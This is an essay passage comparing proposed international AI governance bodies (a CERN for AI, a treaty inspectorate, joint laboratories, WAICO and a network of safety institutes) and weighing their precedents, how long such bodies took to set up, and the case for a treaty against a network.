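People who call for a "CERN for AI" want different things. The AI Safety Project described by Ho and colleagues would bring together leading researchers and give them the computing power and advanced models to study how to make AI safer on a scale no university can afford. European politicians more often want a laboratory that would help Europe catch up in AI. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does.

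The most ambitious version is a laboratory that builds the strongest models on behalf of many governments. Some supporters want it to be the only lab allowed to do so. They hope this would end the race between companies and between countries, because nobody could gain by skimping on safety. Scher and colleagues allow for something similar at the end of the halt they propose, when a project under global monitoring could cautiously resume development.

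Such a laboratory would concentrate enormous capability in one place. If it were the only legal developer, outsiders would have no rival model to compare with its own, and a single mistake or theft could affect everyone. Its governing council would also control a technology that its members could use against other countries or their own citizens. Supporters can reply that a few companies already have this kind of power and answer to far fewer people. That is a strong objection to the present situation, but the governments on the council might still fail to share control fairly, or one of them might take over the laboratory in a crisis.

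The comparison with CERN also has limits. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Its members could agree to this because particle physics had little immediate military or commercial value. A laboratory that built frontier models couldn't publish them without making them available to attackers as well.

A laboratory that did only safety research could publish much more and would concentrate less power. Its main problem would be getting models to study, because companies might not share their best ones. It could partly solve this by doing a lot of useful work on open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed models, at least in cyber abilities. But it would still miss problems that first appear in the newest models or during training. Ho and colleagues also doubt it is worth drawing safety researchers away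 from the companies that build the models.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares these designs with each other and with the Network. The entries for bodies that don't exist yet are estimates.

| Design | Access to unreleased models | Technical staff | Speed of decision | Power to act | Acceptability to the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | None of its own | Many experts, but no testing teams | Weeks or months for a brief, a year for a report | None | Easiest for both to tolerate, since it binds neither |
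| Inspectorate | Yes, if the treaty grants it | Would compete with companies and institutes for the same people | Slow to change its rules, faster to inspect | Strong on paper, but members have to enforce its findings | Neither has agreed to one |
| Joint safety laboratory | Only if developers share | Good, if it can pay enough | Fast in research, slow on budgets | None | Possible on subjects with few secrets |
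| Joint frontier laboratory | Builds its own | Would need many of the world's best developers | Depends on how many governments must agree | Full control of its own models | Very low at present |
| WAICO | None so far | Unknown | Unknown | None so far over developers | China leads it, and the US is wary |
| The Network | Through the national agreements of a few members | Strong in Britain, uneven elsewhere | Months for guidance, days for a single institute's test | None, though the EU has legal powers of its own | The US is a member and China is not |

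The proposals that would give a new body the most power are the least acceptable to the United States and China, whose agreement they need, because those two countries have the most to lose from inspections. At the G20 in 2026, the American government argued against creating any new oversight bodies.

Staffing is a less obvious constraint. The American centre has struggled to find enough people to serve one country, and the same few private evaluators already work for several companies and governments. An inspectorate would have to recruit from this small group. If it hired 50 experienced testers in its first year, it could easily weaken the national institutes just as it began to rely on them.

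### How long the precedents took

Supporters of each design point to a body that already works. None of the older ones started quickly.

| Body | Proposal | Working rules | Time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | June 1987, when two UN agencies had called for it | November 1988, when its first meeting divided up the work | 17 months | First report in August 1990 |
| IAEA | December 1953, in a speech by President Eisenhower | January 1961, when it adopted its first inspection rules | About 7 years | Rules for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material in 1971 |
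| CERN | December 1949, in a proposal by the physicist Louis de Broglie | September 1954, when its convention took effect | Almost 5 years | First accelerator in 1957 |
| UN panel on AI | September 2024, when UN members agreed to create it | August 2025, when the General Assembly set its terms | 11 months | Preliminary report in July 2026 |
| WAICO | July 2025 | July 2026, when countries signed its founding agreement | 12 months | Not fully operational by November 2026 |

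The IAEA is the most relevant precedent for a treaty body, and it took the longest. It opened in 1957, but its members argued for more than three years before adopting any inspection rules. If an AI inspectorate took as long to get from proposal to first rules, a proposal made in December 2026 would lead to rules in early 2034. Even when the IAEA's rules were mature, its inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991.

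The two newer bodies were set up faster, partly because they require much less of their members. A country can join WAICO or send an expert to the UN panel without opening its data centres to inspection. Their speed is therefore weak evidence of how long governments would need to agree on inspections.

### Treaty body or network?

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country, because any developer outside it could carry on. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. A network of institutes can't solve this problem, because its members have made no promises about what they will build or release.

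The Network's history supports these proposals. In September 2026, an informal American request was enough to cut off UK AISI's early access to new models. The Network couldn't stop the US, its strongest member, from doing this to the UK, the closest US partner, so it has little chance of restraining China, which isn't a member.

Sceptics reply that a treaty would not bind a great power either. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later. The United States and China would be much harder to punish. On this view, governments follow international rules mainly when the rules suit them. Ho and colleagues cite anti-money-laundering standards, which many countries apply without being full members of the body that sets them. Sceptics also argue that the United States and China could slow down without a new organisation,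 which would be powerless if they chose not to.

Two governments may both want to slow down and still race, because neither can tell whether the other has stopped. Inspectors can help by giving each side enough warning of cheating to respond, even without the power to force anyone to comply. This seems to me the best argument for a treaty body. A network of testing institutes can't substitute for one, since an institute sees only the models that a developer chooses to show it.

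The stronger objection to a new body is that it would take too long. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. The IAEA needed seven years to produce its first inspection rules, and AI could change radically in that time. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), which draws on 714 policy documents from the UN and other international organisations, recommends practical cooperation in particular fields rather than waiting for a comprehensive agreement. Institutes can already work this way. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days and can rewrite a test without parliamentary ratification.

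Supporters of a treaty argue that governments can move quickly when they are frightened. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks. However, they had been discussing a ban for years, and they succeeded partly because they left out underground tests, which would have required inspections they couldn't agree on. It would be harder to leave inspections out of an AI treaty, because a training run is much easier to hide than an explosion in the atmosphere.

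The other answer is to build the treaty in stages. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and measures to build trust, and add the strict limits only when governments were ready. A finished draft would also save time if a disaster changed governments' minds. This makes the plan more realistic, but the early stages would not stop anyone from building a more dangerous model.

The claim that networks adapt faster also needs qualification. A single institute can act within days, but the ten members together took 20 months to produce voluntary guidance on one type of test. They would probably need longer to agree on anything that cost their own companies money.

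The early stages of a treaty would overlap with work that the institutes could do now. The United States and China have agreed to discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment, and each will want to know whether the other's results are genuine. Neither is likely to hand over an unreleased model so that the other can check. Institutes could start with an open-weight model, which both sides can download, and try to prove to each other that a set of results came from that model and that nobody had edited the records.
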